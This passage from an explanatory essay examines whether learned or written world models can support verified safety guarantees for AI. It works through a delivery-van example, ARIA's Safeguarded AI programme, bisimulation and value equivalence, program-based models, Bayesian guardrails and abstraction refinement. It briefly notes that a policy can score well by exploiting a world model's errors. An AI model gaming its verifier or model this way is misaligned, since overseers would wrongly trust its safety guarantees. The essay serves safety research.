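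These figures are lower limits, and an error often does no damage, as when the van misjudges the friction of an empty road. But a policy may do well in the model by exploiting the model's errors, so $\epsilon$ measured on ordinary drives may be too low for the drives the policy chooses.

In the formula, $\epsilon$ must also limit the chance of an error at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. An average error rate isn't enough, because the same average can give very different chances of an error-free trip. If the model is wrong at exactly one random step in every 1,000-step trip, its average error rate is 0.001 and none of its trips are error-free. If it is wrong throughout one trip in 1,000, perhaps on the first icy morning of the year, the average is the same but 99.9% of its trips are error-free.

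Designers can shorten the period the guarantee must cover. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the AI operate for a limited time, then stop or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the guarantee is 99% over ten steps. It falls back to 37% over a hundred such periods in a row, unless the checks between them use new observations to catch the model's mistakes.

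All of this assumes that someone can estimate $\epsilon$. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learning a predictive model together with a symbolic abstraction of it, and cites recent work in which researchers could measure the abstraction's error. Even when the predictions are good, *Towards Safe World Models* lists errors in observation, memory, evaluation, execution and feedback that can lead to unsafe decisions. For example, the van might have a perfect model of friction but still drive too fast because a dirty camera hides the ice.

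### Is the world too complex?

Weather, crowds and economies can amplify tiny differences, so perhaps nobody can model them well enough for a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker instead of false. They add that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, but an explicit assumption can still be false. People might also trust a calculated probability of 99.9999% more than a list of successful tests, even if the probability depends on a guess about friction.

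They also argue that an AI is a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this requires the world to be predictable enough to model. But the AI's own model might be unreadable, so its success wouldn't show that people could audit or verify a model of the same quality. The AI might also succeed by reacting to events as they happen, as good drivers do, without predicting them far in advance.

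It is harder to say whether the world model must be as capable as the AI it helps to check. Supporters can point out that it only has to predict what the specification covers. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove that a protocol is secure, under stated assumptions, without modelling its users. A guarantee that an AI never copies itself to another computer might likewise need only a modest model.

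Sceptics answer that almost anything can affect a safety variable, so predicting that variable may be as hard as predicting everything. They also note that existing tools work for bridges and protocols. The proposal would add something new only if a world model could be good enough to check outputs those tools can't handle and still simple enough to trust. One candidate is a detailed model of the human body, which could be used to check the molecules a drug-design AI proposes, regardless of what else the AI knows. Nobody has such a model yet, so the argument remains open. The approach looks most convincing for narrow specifications, where designers can say in advance which factors matter.

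If the designers learn the model from data, it may be confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations. In theory, *Bayesian* methods solve this by keeping many candidate models and giving each a probability. When the candidates' predictions about a situation differ, this signals that the AI should be careful. Calculating the probabilities exactly is usually infeasible, but Dalrymple and colleagues think that recent approximations are promising. But the candidates might all make the same mistake. For example, a thousand models trained on data about braking on dry roads could all make the same wrong prediction about ice.

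### Can anyone define harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition of harm as a starting point. The definition gives every outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and compares that utility with a *default utility*, which is what the person could normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and a different action would have led to a better one.

Suppose the van overtakes a cyclist too closely and she falls. If her outcome has a utility of 0.3, the default utility is 0.8, and waiting behind her would have led to a utility of 0.8, then overtaking harmed her.

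Other cases depend heavily on the default. Suppose a customer gets her medicine a day late, with a utility of 0.6, when a faster route would have led to 0.9. The van harmed her if the default is punctual delivery, at 0.9, but not if the default is no delivery, at 0.5. The definition is precise, but someone still has to decide what people are entitled to expect. Dalrymple and colleagues say that applying the definition in a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge".

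They point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, so the problem isn't specific to theirs. That is fair, but a verifier can make an incomplete definition look more authoritative than it is. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by defining safety for the whole system. For example, nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but "the van doesn't collide with anyone" is easier to formalise.

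Dalrymple and colleagues suggest some useful specifications that don't mention harm: computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places. None of these would make an AI safe in general, but each would need a far smaller world model than a ban on harm would.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

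The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has been trying to put these ideas into practice since 2024. Dalrymple was the first director of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA planned to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world only through a verified "gatekeeper".

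In April 2025, nine teams began work on applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of them. One wanted to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. Grid operators had not adopted the learning methods involved because those methods lacked safety guarantees. The other team planned to use probabilistic models to check AI systems that manage business processes.

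ARIA (2025) also invited proposals, due by 1 October, for a single £18 million grant for the programme's machine-learning research. It cancelled the grant soon afterwards. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI was advancing faster than he had expected and that general-purpose models would probably soon have the abilities the grant was meant to develop. ARIA instead put the money into tools for writing models and checking proofs.

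According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA then dropped a second round on physical systems and moved the focus of its applications to cybersecurity, though existing projects would finish as planned. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than general chat access, but concluded that fast progress had disproved the idea that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser.

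In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by having AI agents write software and other designs together with proofs that they are correct. She notes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. Part of the programme therefore develops ways to show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

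The programme has so far delivered mostly groundwork. Its theory teams are working towards a dissertation-length definition of languages in which, as ARIA puts it, designers could "soundly over approximate" many kinds of system. A team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library and mathematical models of supply processes, and identified promising uses for AI. It was still working with companies to build and test the resulting products. ARIA has yet to announce which teams it will fund for the cybersecurity work.

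The programme has moved away from the hardest part of the original proposal. A world model for software can be much simpler than one for a power grid, because a processor has a fixed set of instructions, while a grid also depends on what people do, which is much harder to specify. Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices, but the programme ends in 2027.

### Attacks from outside the model

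An attacker will look for whatever the world model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. A proof about the software doesn't cover this attack if it relies on a model in which memory keeps what the program stored.

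They propose extending the proofs down to processors, memory and sensors that either meet their specifications or reveal tampering. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for cybersecurity proposals, takes the same view. It points out that a compiler can turn correct source code into a vulnerable program, and that attackers can target each layer below the verified one.

Such proofs used to take a prohibitive amount of work. The call gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify. AI is making such proofs easier to produce. In a benchmark that the call cites, language models could write programs with valid proofs for 82% of specifications in one verification language and 27% in another.

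Google DeepMind went much further in a 2026 project on the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the team verified the compiled program rather than its source code. AI agents first had to model the processor's instructions, registers and memory, as well as system calls and how Linux runs a process. They then wrote about 1.2 million lines on the encryption and 5.3 million lines to check the program's instructions against the model. They flagged about 1% of the code for people to review.

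The project took four weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*, and covered only parts of the protocol, in which it found no new flaws. The proof failed on older versions of Signal because of security flaws that Signal had since fixed, which is some evidence that the specification was strict enough to catch real mistakes.

Even a proof about the compiled program does not cover the phone's user. ARIA acknowledges in its call that a specification may be incomplete, that designers may overlook ways to attack and that their assumptions may fail in use. It therefore plans eight-week cycles in which teams build and verify a system for six weeks, an independent team attacks it for a week, and the builders review the results in the last week. ARIA also limits its claims to attacks that work purely by sending data to a machine. It estimates that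 these account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even a perfect model of the machine would omit the methods behind most of that cost, such as phishing, other ways of deceiving people and tampering with suppliers.

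## Should a world model be learned from data or written in a readable form?

Designers can write a readable world model when they can list the objects and rules that matter, as in a board game. They still depend on learned models for busy streets seen through a camera. But a model trained only to predict reward may drop whatever the reward leaves out. If the designers later write a safety rule about one of those things, nothing in the model will correspond to it.

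### What a learned model keeps

The information a learned model keeps depends on what engineers train it to predict. One common method compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers and trains a second network to redraw the image from that list. The list therefore has to preserve everything visible, including the clouds. *Towards Safe World Models* would call most of this detail irrelevant to decisions. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) points out that a representation learned by reconstruction stores distracting details but can serve other tasks later.

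MuZero works differently. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe its three networks:

1. The first turns recent observations, such as a board position, into a list of numbers called the *hidden state*.
2. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
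3. The third looks at a hidden state and estimates its *value*, meaning the total reward still to come, and which actions look promising.

A search program uses these networks to try out sequences of actions before it makes a real move. Training compares the networks' predictions, up to five steps ahead, with the rewards that followed, the actions the search rated highest and later value estimates. Training does not require the hidden state to resemble the real state.

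This was enough for MuZero to match AlphaZero, an earlier program that had been given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. MuZero also beat the previous best method in 42 of 57 Atari games. A world model can evidently leave out a great deal and still support excellent planning, if planning is judged by the reward it earns.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why. Planning programs repeatedly calculate the *Bellman update*, which adds the next reward to the discounted worth of the next state:

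$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = E[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,]$$

Here the policy $\pi$ chooses the action $a$, $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $v$ is any function that gives each state a number. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every combination of policy and function from those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results from either model, so the designers can choose the simpler one.

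In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) study a looser version, which requires only that the model get each policy's total reward right. They prove that the best policy in such a model is also the best in reality, which makes these models attractive. They also prove that the model can give any behaviour to features that don't affect the reward, such as the background of an image. This should worry anyone who plans to use these models to check safety.

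### The broken vase

Suppose the van has to deliver a vase. The smooth road earns 8 points and the rough road earns 10 because it is faster, but the rough road always breaks the vase. The reward doesn't account for the vase.

| State | Smooth road | Rough road |
|---|---|---|
| At the depot, vase intact | 8 points, arrives intact | 10 points, arrives broken |
| At the depot, vase broken | 8 points, arrives broken | 10 points, arrives broken |
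| At the customer, vase intact | No reward, nothing changes | No reward, nothing changes |
| At the customer, vase broken | No reward, nothing changes | No reward, nothing changes |

*Bisimulation* is a strict test of whether a model can merge two states. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, give the standard definition. States $s$ and $t$ belong to the same group if, for every action $a$ and every group $C$,

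$$r(s,a) = r(t,a) \quad \text{and} \quad P(C \mid s,a) = P(C \mid t,a).$$

The two states must give the same rewards and be equally likely to lead into each group. To find the groups, a program starts with all the states in one group and keeps splitting any group whose members differ in either respect.

The first split separates the depot from the customer, because only the depot states yield reward. Within each pair, the rewards are identical, and every action at the depot leads to the customer. The splitting therefore stops with two groups, "at the depot" and "at the customer", which leaves the vase out of the model. A planner using this two-state model picks the rough road, which is the correct choice under the reward.

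Now the designers add a safety specification that the vase must arrive intact. The world model omits the vase's condition because the reward did, so it has only one state for being at the customer, whether the vase is intact or broken. No verifier can use this model to calculate the probability that the vase is intact.

The designers could instead subtract 5 points from the reward whenever the van breaks the vase. Driving on the rough road with an intact vase would then earn 5 points, so the model would represent the two depot states separately and the van would take the smooth road. But the two customer states would remain merged, because no reward depends on the vase after the van arrives. A rule that the van must tell the customer about a breakage would still have no separate "broken" state to refer to.

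Exact bisimulation is also too fussy for real data, where no two states match perfectly. Researchers therefore use a distance between states. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, give it as

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \big[(1-c)\,|r(s,a) - r(t,a)| + c\,W(s,t,a)\big],$$

where $W$ measures how far apart the next states are likely to be and $c$ is a weight between 0 and 1. With $c = 0.5$ and a penalty of 5 points, the two depot states are 2.5 apart. With a penalty of 0.01 they are only 0.005 apart, and a model that merges everything closer than 0.01 will lose the vase again. So a safety factor can disappear from the model even when the designers did include it in the reward, if they gave it a small weight.

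### Do real networks discard this much?

The theory allows a value-equivalent model to discard the vase but doesn't require it to, so a real network might keep it. Even then, the model could wrongly predict that the vase survives every rough road, because nothing constrains how an unrewarded feature behaves. The safety specification could then refer to the vase, but the verifier would approve the plan that breaks the real one.

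*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) plotted MuZero's hidden states and found that states with similar values end up close together. In one of the tasks, MountainCar, a weak car has to rock its way up a hill. States a few moments apart in that task also have similar values, so the plot can't show whether the network grouped states by value or by closeness in time.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues trained a network so that the distances between its internal states match the bisimulation distance. In a simulated motorway drive, the network learned to ignore clouds, weather and the time of day. On tasks with distracting videos in the background, it performed much better than methods based on reconstruction.

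Whether a van's network learns to track the weather depends on its training data. The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* uses clouds as an example of something a driving AI would learn to notice, because heavy clouds go with rain, and rain affects visibility and handling. But if every road in the training data has the same grip, the weather doesn't affect the reward, and training gives the network no incentive to store it. This becomes a problem when the van leaves the simulator and drives on roads where rain does reduce grip.

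Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, that the usual metric can't represent certain distinctive scenarios. They traced the problem to an imprecise measure of the reward gap and proposed a better one. This change still won't make the representation include a vase that doesn't affect any reward.

A model trained for reward can also predict the reward itself unreliably. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 20 or 30 copies of MuZero on each of three games and compared the rewards the learned model predicted for various policies with the rewards those policies earned. The predictions got worse the more a policy differed from the ones that had gathered the training data. MuZero still played well because its search favours actions it already rates highly, and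 the model predicts those most accurately.

This matters for audits because auditors often want to ask about behaviour the system hasn't tried. If the van has always taken the rough road, its model's predictions about the smooth road are the least reliable.

An auditor could try to inspect a learned world model's hidden states. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) adds a decoder, a network that turns these states back into pictures. But if the hidden state is the same for an intact vase and a broken one, the decoded picture can't reliably show whether the vase is broken.

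### Telling the model what to keep

Value equivalence also suggests a remedy. The functions $v$ don't all have to come from the reward, so designers can add one for each thing they want the model to track. For example, $f$ could be 1 if the vase is broken and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the correct update for taking the rough road from the depot with an intact vase is $10 + 0.9 \times 1 = 10.9$. A model in which the vase survives gives 10, so it is no longer value equivalent, and training would count the difference as an error. In practice, the added function could simply be an extra output that predicts breakages.

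Grimm and colleagues' 2020 paper shows that each function designers add shrinks the set of acceptable models, until only a perfect description of the environment is left. In the vase example, four independent functions, one per state, are enough to fix every transition if the policies together cover both actions. A real street has far too many states for this, and value equivalence was meant to avoid modelling everything.

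In three small tasks, including one where the agent has to catch a falling object, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models of the same size trained to predict every transition. The advantage was largest for the smallest models. Each safety function uses some of the model's limited capacity, though a handful would probably use little of it.

Designers can include a short list of safety factors in a learned world model, such as whether anything has broken, without making the model reconstruct irrelevant details such as clouds. But they have to think of those factors before training, and somebody has to record breakages in the training data.

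### World models written as programs

A readable model makes such omissions easier to spot. An engineer could write the vase example as a causal graph, with arrows from the choice of road to the amount of shaking and from shaking to breakage, or as a program with a line that marks a fragile parcel as broken after a rough road. If that line is missing, a reviewer who cares about vases can notice and add it without retraining anything.

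Writing such programs by hand is slow, so researchers now have language models do it. WorldCoder, a system from 2024, works roughly like this:

1. The agent acts and records what happened.
2. A language model writes a Python program that should predict the recorded outcomes and rewards.
3. The computer runs the program on the records and reports the wrong predictions.
4. The language model repairs the program, and the agent plans with the result.

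In grid worlds, WorldCoder needed less experience than neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. It also favors programs that leave some way to earn a reward, which encourages the agent to explore. This is sensible in a puzzle but incautious, because if the records contain nothing about the rough road, the program is likely to predict a good outcome from taking it.

A single program gets unwieldy as a world grows. PoE-World (2025) combines many short programs instead, each of which predicts one aspect of how things behave. It multiplies their predictions, with a learned weight $\theta_i$ for each program:

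$$p(\text{next state}) \propto \prod_i p_i(\text{next state})^{\theta_i}$$

PoE-World learned to model the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from a small amount of play, and its models carried over to new levels. But it starts from a list of the objects on the screen, whereas MuZero starts from the pixels.

The short programs are easy to read one at a time, but the combination is harder. Say one program gives the vase an 80% chance of breaking and has a weight of 2, while another gives it 30% and has a weight of 1. The combined chance is

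$$\frac{0.8^2 \times 0.3}{0.8^2 \times 0.3 + 0.2^2 \times 0.7} \approx 87\%,$$

which is higher than either. With hundreds of programs, a reviewer would have to run the model to learn what it predicts, just as with a neural network.

Games suit this approach best because they have exact rules. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind had a language model turn the written rules of ten games, plus some sample play, into Python programs, and then used ordinary search to choose moves. These players matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of the ten games. Four of the games were new, so the language model couldn't have memorised how to play them. The researchers didn't compare these players with one that used a neural world model, such as MuZero.

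Overall, programs do well when data are scarce and someone has already divided the world into objects, while neural models do better with raw images. For now, a readable model of a street would need a neural network to first find the pedestrians in the images, and an auditor can't check that network by reading it.

### Many theories instead of one

A program that fits all the records can still be wrong about what comes next. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would keep many explanations at once. One part would generate theories that explain the data and assign each a probability, and the other would answer questions by drawing on all of them. The system is meant to have no goals of its own, and one intended use is as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm.

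The probabilities come from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid \text{theory}) \times P(\text{theory})$$

Suppose rough roads either never break a vase or break one in ten, and each theory starts with a probability of 50%. After 20 unbroken vases, the second theory has a probability of $0.9^{20}/(1 + 0.9^{20}) \approx 11\%$. Averaging over both theories puts the risk of a break on the next trip at about 1%.

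A cautious designer might prefer a pessimistic but plausible theory to the average. In theoretical work from 2024, Bengio and colleagues studied guardrails that use such theories. In a simple version, the van would plan for the worst theory that has a probability of at least 5%. After 20 trips, it would assume a risk of 10% and avoid the rough road if that was too high. After 40 trips without a breakage, the pessimistic theory's probability would have fallen to about 1.5%, so the van would no longer need to plan for it.

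Bengio and colleagues proved bounds on the true risk for guardrails of this kind, but they assumed that the true theory was on the list and started with some probability. Keeping many theories doesn't help when they all leave out the same thing, as with the thousand models trained only on dry roads.

A working system would also have to use neural networks to propose theories and estimate their probabilities, and those networks would need checking too. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

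### Could a model of the open world be small enough to read?

People disagree about this partly because they have different expectations about how many rules a model of the world would need. A street might contain 50 kinds of object, which makes 1,225 possible pairs. If each pair needed its own ten lines of code, a model of how they interact would take about 12,000 lines, which a determined team could read. With 10,000 kinds of object, there would be about 50 million pairs and 500 million lines. General rules would shorten the model, since one rule about brittle things hitting hard things covers both a vase hitting a kerb and a vase hitting a bollard. How many interactions such rules can cover is an open question.

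*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* is optimistic that people can interpret even world models learned from data. It relies on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, that the useful ways of dividing up the world depend mostly on the world itself. If so, an AI would arrive at many of the same concepts as people. The essay adds that an AI's planner and other parts all have to look things up in the same world model, which should push the model towards a consistent format. Someone who worked out that format could then read the whole model at once instead of one concept at a time.

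Current language models don't fit this picture very well, as the essay admits. After researchers edited one to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered questions about the tower accordingly but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. The model evidently didn't store its facts about Rome in one place. The essay suggests that more capable systems will have a stronger need for a single store, which may be true but hasn't been shown.

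Sceptics doubt that translating a model into code would help much. A program that recognises objects in photographs has to distinguish tens of thousands of categories. If it were five million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names, it would be only slightly easier to understand than the network it replaced. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need more than 12 working years just to read it.

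Supporters of code reply that it is still easier to work with than a network. A computer can simplify a program without changing what it does, and can prove things about it. This is a real advantage, but such proofs don't address the sceptics' worry about whether the program describes the world.

I find the sceptics more convincing on perception and the optimists more convincing on the steps that follow. Nobody is likely to write a readable account of what makes a patch of pixels a vase. But once the vase has been identified, people can state the few facts that matter to a delivery van. Even a perfectly readable model, however, won't contain what training discarded. According to the optimistic essay, a model keeps only what bears on its decisions, so a driving AI would probably discard the planes overhead. If the van's model were trained on the wrong reward, it would discard the vase for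 the same reason.

### Testing a simulator that trains other systems

Errors in a learned world model matter most when engineers use it as a simulator to train or test another system. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, describes a simulator that understates the risk of skidding in rain. A vehicle trained in it may learn to drive too fast, and will still pass its test if the testers use the same simulator.

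The road model that fixed friction at 0.8 had the same fault, since it left the van too little distance to stop on wet roads. Running a million more trips in that simulator would only make the designers more confident, but a few braking tests on a real wet road would expose the mistake.

Such errors can be hard to notice because, as the brief warns, a simulated scene can look right while its physics is wrong. It adds that different designs fail in different ways. Some video generators lose track of objects, while systems with explicit 3D geometry may still get wrong how a scene changes. Newer benchmarks test whether generated videos obey physical laws or help to train robots, but the brief concludes that none gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. It recommends that regulators keep requiring rigorous field tests in the meantime.

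It also matters who runs the tests. A city that wants to buy a driverless shuttle can't stage every rare accident on a real street, so it needs a simulator, and the most useful one often belongs to the company selling the shuttle. The brief therefore asks that the people who carry out the evaluation and those who choose the test conditions be independent. It discloses that one of its authors, Fei-Fei Li, runs World Labs, a company that builds world models.

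Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, a response to the brief, turns this into questions for whoever deploys a system, including what the simulator must represent for its intended use, what real-world evidence shows that it does, and where it stops being reliable. The response ties validation to the use rather than the type of model, so a simulator that predicts the van's arrival times perfectly may be valid for planning a timetable but useless for predicting whether the vase will survive.

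Neither document reports an experiment, but He and colleagues' results suggest two checks to start with. Since a learned model is least accurate for unfamiliar behaviour, testers should compare its predictions with real outcomes on the drives that the newly trained van chooses, not just on the human drives that supplied the data. They should also measure safety factors such as skids and breakages directly, because a simulator can predict the total reward correctly while getting these factors wrong.

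## How can designers choose the level of detail?

Designers can use data to decide how much detail a model needs, but only for common events. Rare hazards appear too seldom in the data to guide this choice, so someone has to ask what could go wrong and add the relevant factors.

### Letting the data decide

A common method is to fit each candidate model to, say, 80% of the recorded trips, measure its error on the other 20% and keep the model with the lowest error. A model with a useless factor tends to fit coincidences in the first set, which makes its predictions on the second set worse.

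The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, uses all the data and charges for each parameter instead:

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln \hat L$$

Here $k$ is the number of parameters the model estimates, $n$ is the number of data points, and $\hat L$ is the probability of the data under the best-fitting parameters. A lower BIC is better, so an extra parameter is worth adding only if it raises $2 \ln \hat L$ by more than $\ln n$.

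*Minimum description length* treats the choice as a compression problem. It selects the model that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and then describe the data using that model. In simple cases, each parameter takes about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits to describe, and the method selects the same model as BIC.

Suppose the van's designers have records of 10,000 trips, two of them on ice. They know from long experience that one in 1,000 ordinary trips ends in a crash, and they want to decide whether to give icy trips a separate crash risk. In truth, half of all icy trips end in a crash. The extra parameter adds a penalty of $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$.

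| Crashes on the two icy trips | Chance of this | Gain in $2 \ln \hat L$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 4 | 0.004 | Drop ice |
| One | 1 in 2 | 11.0 | Keep ice |
| Two | 1 in 4 | 27.6 | Keep ice |

With one crash in the two trips on ice, the best estimate of the risk on ice is one half, which gives the two trips a probability of 0.25. The ordinary risk gives them a probability of $0.001 \times 0.999$, so twice the logarithm of the ratio is 11.0.

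The designers therefore have a one in four chance of dropping a factor that makes a trip 500 times as dangerous. A smaller penalty wouldn't help, because the gain is almost zero when neither trip ends in a crash. If the ordinary risk of a crash were one in 100, a single crash on ice would produce a gain of only 6.5, and BIC would keep ice only if both trips ended in a crash.

Held-out error is no better a guide. If the engineers choose the held-out 20% of trips at random, there is a 64% chance that it includes neither of the two icy trips, in which case the test can't distinguish a model that includes ice from one that doesn't.

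None of these criteria has a term for severity, so they count a crash as one badly predicted event, the same as a late parcel. More driving of the same kind helps only slowly. If the risk on ice were one in 100, still ten times the ordinary risk, the designers would need 459 icy trips for a 99% chance of seeing at least one crash. With two icy trips in every 10,000, that means about 2.3 million trips. In the original case, 20 deliberate runs on an icy test track would help far more, since the chance of no crash in 20 runs is about one in a million. But the designers would have to suspect that ice was a problem before they could plan this test.

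### Choosing a model to plan with

A planner needs good decisions more than good predictions. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose between models by how much reward the resulting plan could lose. An *abstraction* $h$ sorts detailed states into coarser ones, and the planner learns its model from the sorted data. With high probability, the loss is at most

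$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(\text{Appr}(h) + \text{Estm}(h)\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The approximation error, $\text{Appr}(h)$, comes from merging states that have different rewards or lead to different places, and no amount of data reduces it. The estimation error comes from having too little data:

$$\text{Estm}(h) = \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n_h}\ln\frac{2\,|h(S)|\,|A|}{\delta}}$$

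$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|h(S)|$ the number of coarse states, $|A|$ the number of actions and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the bound fails. The important quantity is $n_h$, the number of times the least visited state-action pair appears in the data. Splitting "road" into "ordinary road" and "icy road" lowers the approximation error but can cut $n_h$ from thousands to one.

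Nobody knows the approximation error in advance, so Jiang and colleagues estimate from the data whether the finer model is worth having:

1. Fit the coarse model and calculate how much each action is worth in each state.
2. Recalculate these values for one step with the finer model.
3. Find the largest change in any value.
4. Choose the finer model if this change is at least twice its estimation error, calculated with $\delta/3$ in place of $\delta$. Otherwise, choose the coarse one.

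The chosen model's bound is provably nearly as good as the better candidate's, up to a factor that grows with how far ahead the planner looks.

This method gives rare dangers more weight than BIC does because it measures loss as the shortfall from the worst starting state, not the average one. Ice therefore counts in full however seldom it occurs. But the test still needs data. Suppose there are two kinds of road and two speeds, $\delta = 0.05$, and the van has tried each speed once on ice. The threshold is then about 3.5 times the largest mathematically possible change, so the test picks the model without ice even if the van crashed both times. The van would need at least 13 icy trips at each speed before the test could pick the model with ice.

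This is reasonable given what the method optimises, because a plan for ice based on two trips would be a guess. But the choice of the coarse model doesn't imply that ice is harmless. The bound is also too loose to certify anything. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no approximation error, each combination in this example would need over 100,000 visits before the bound fell below the worst possible loss.

### Adding detail only where a proof needs it

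Both methods so far leave a factor out until the data justify it. Safety engineers can put the burden of proof on the other side by starting with a model that is coarse but sound, so that it allows for everything the real system can do. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, automated this for computer hardware:

1. A program builds a coarse model by merging states that the conditions in the design and the specification don't distinguish.
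2. A verifier checks the specification in the coarse model. If it holds there, it also holds in the real design, and the work is finished.
3. If the verifier finds a violation, the program tries to replay it in the detailed design. If the replay succeeds, the fault is real and the program reports it.
4. If the replay gets stuck, the violation was a false alarm. The program splits the merged state that caused it and goes back to step 2.

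Their simplest example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The specification requires that the light always eventually turn red again. A coarse model merges green and yellow into "go". Because green leads to yellow, "go" can lead back to itself in this model, and the verifier reports that the light could stay on "go" forever. The real light can't do that, so the program separates green from yellow.

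Another example shows where to split a group. Twelve states form four groups of three, and the coarse model allows a path through all four groups. In the detailed system, the only state the path can reach in the third group is state 9, which is a dead end. State 7, also in the third group, does lead to the fourth. The coarse model allows the full path only because it merges these two states, so separating them removes the false route.

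Finding the smallest split that works is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Clarke and colleagues use a faster method that sometimes adds more detail than necessary. They tried it on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers, which two existing verifiers had failed to handle. Their program simplified 144 of about 350 variables, refined the model three times and found a previously unknown bug.

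For the van, the coarse model might only limit friction to between 0.1 and 0.8 everywhere. The specification requires that the van can always stop within the 30 m of road it can see. At 60 km/h the verifier reports a violation, because the van needs 142 m to stop when friction is 0.1. On an open road in winter this is a real fault, and the van has to slow down. In a heated tunnel where friction never drops below 0.6, the van needs only 24 m, so the violation is a false alarm. The designers then add one factor to the model, whether the road is in the tunnel. The model covers ice both before and after this change, even though the data contain no icy trips.

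The chip's engineers could replay every alarm because they had the complete design. Nobody has one for a street, so somebody has to judge whether the tunnel can freeze, and a wrong judgement makes the model unsound. The method also checks only for violations of the given specification, so it will never add road wear to a model if the specification is about stopping.

### Noticing that a factor is missing

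People who work alongside a robot may correct it for reasons its designers never thought of. A robot that represents only the height of a cup above the table will treat every push as information about height. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that first checks whether any reward it can represent explains the push.

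They start from a standard model of human behaviour, in which the probability of an input is proportional to

$$e^{-\beta\, C_\theta},$$

where $C_\theta$ is the cost of the input and its result if the person's priorities are $\theta$. With $\beta = 0$ the person acts at random, and with a very large $\beta$ she nearly always does what is best by her own priorities. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it, and treat a low value for every $\theta$ as a sign that the robot's list of factors is incomplete. For a physical push $u$, the estimate is

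$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)}.$$

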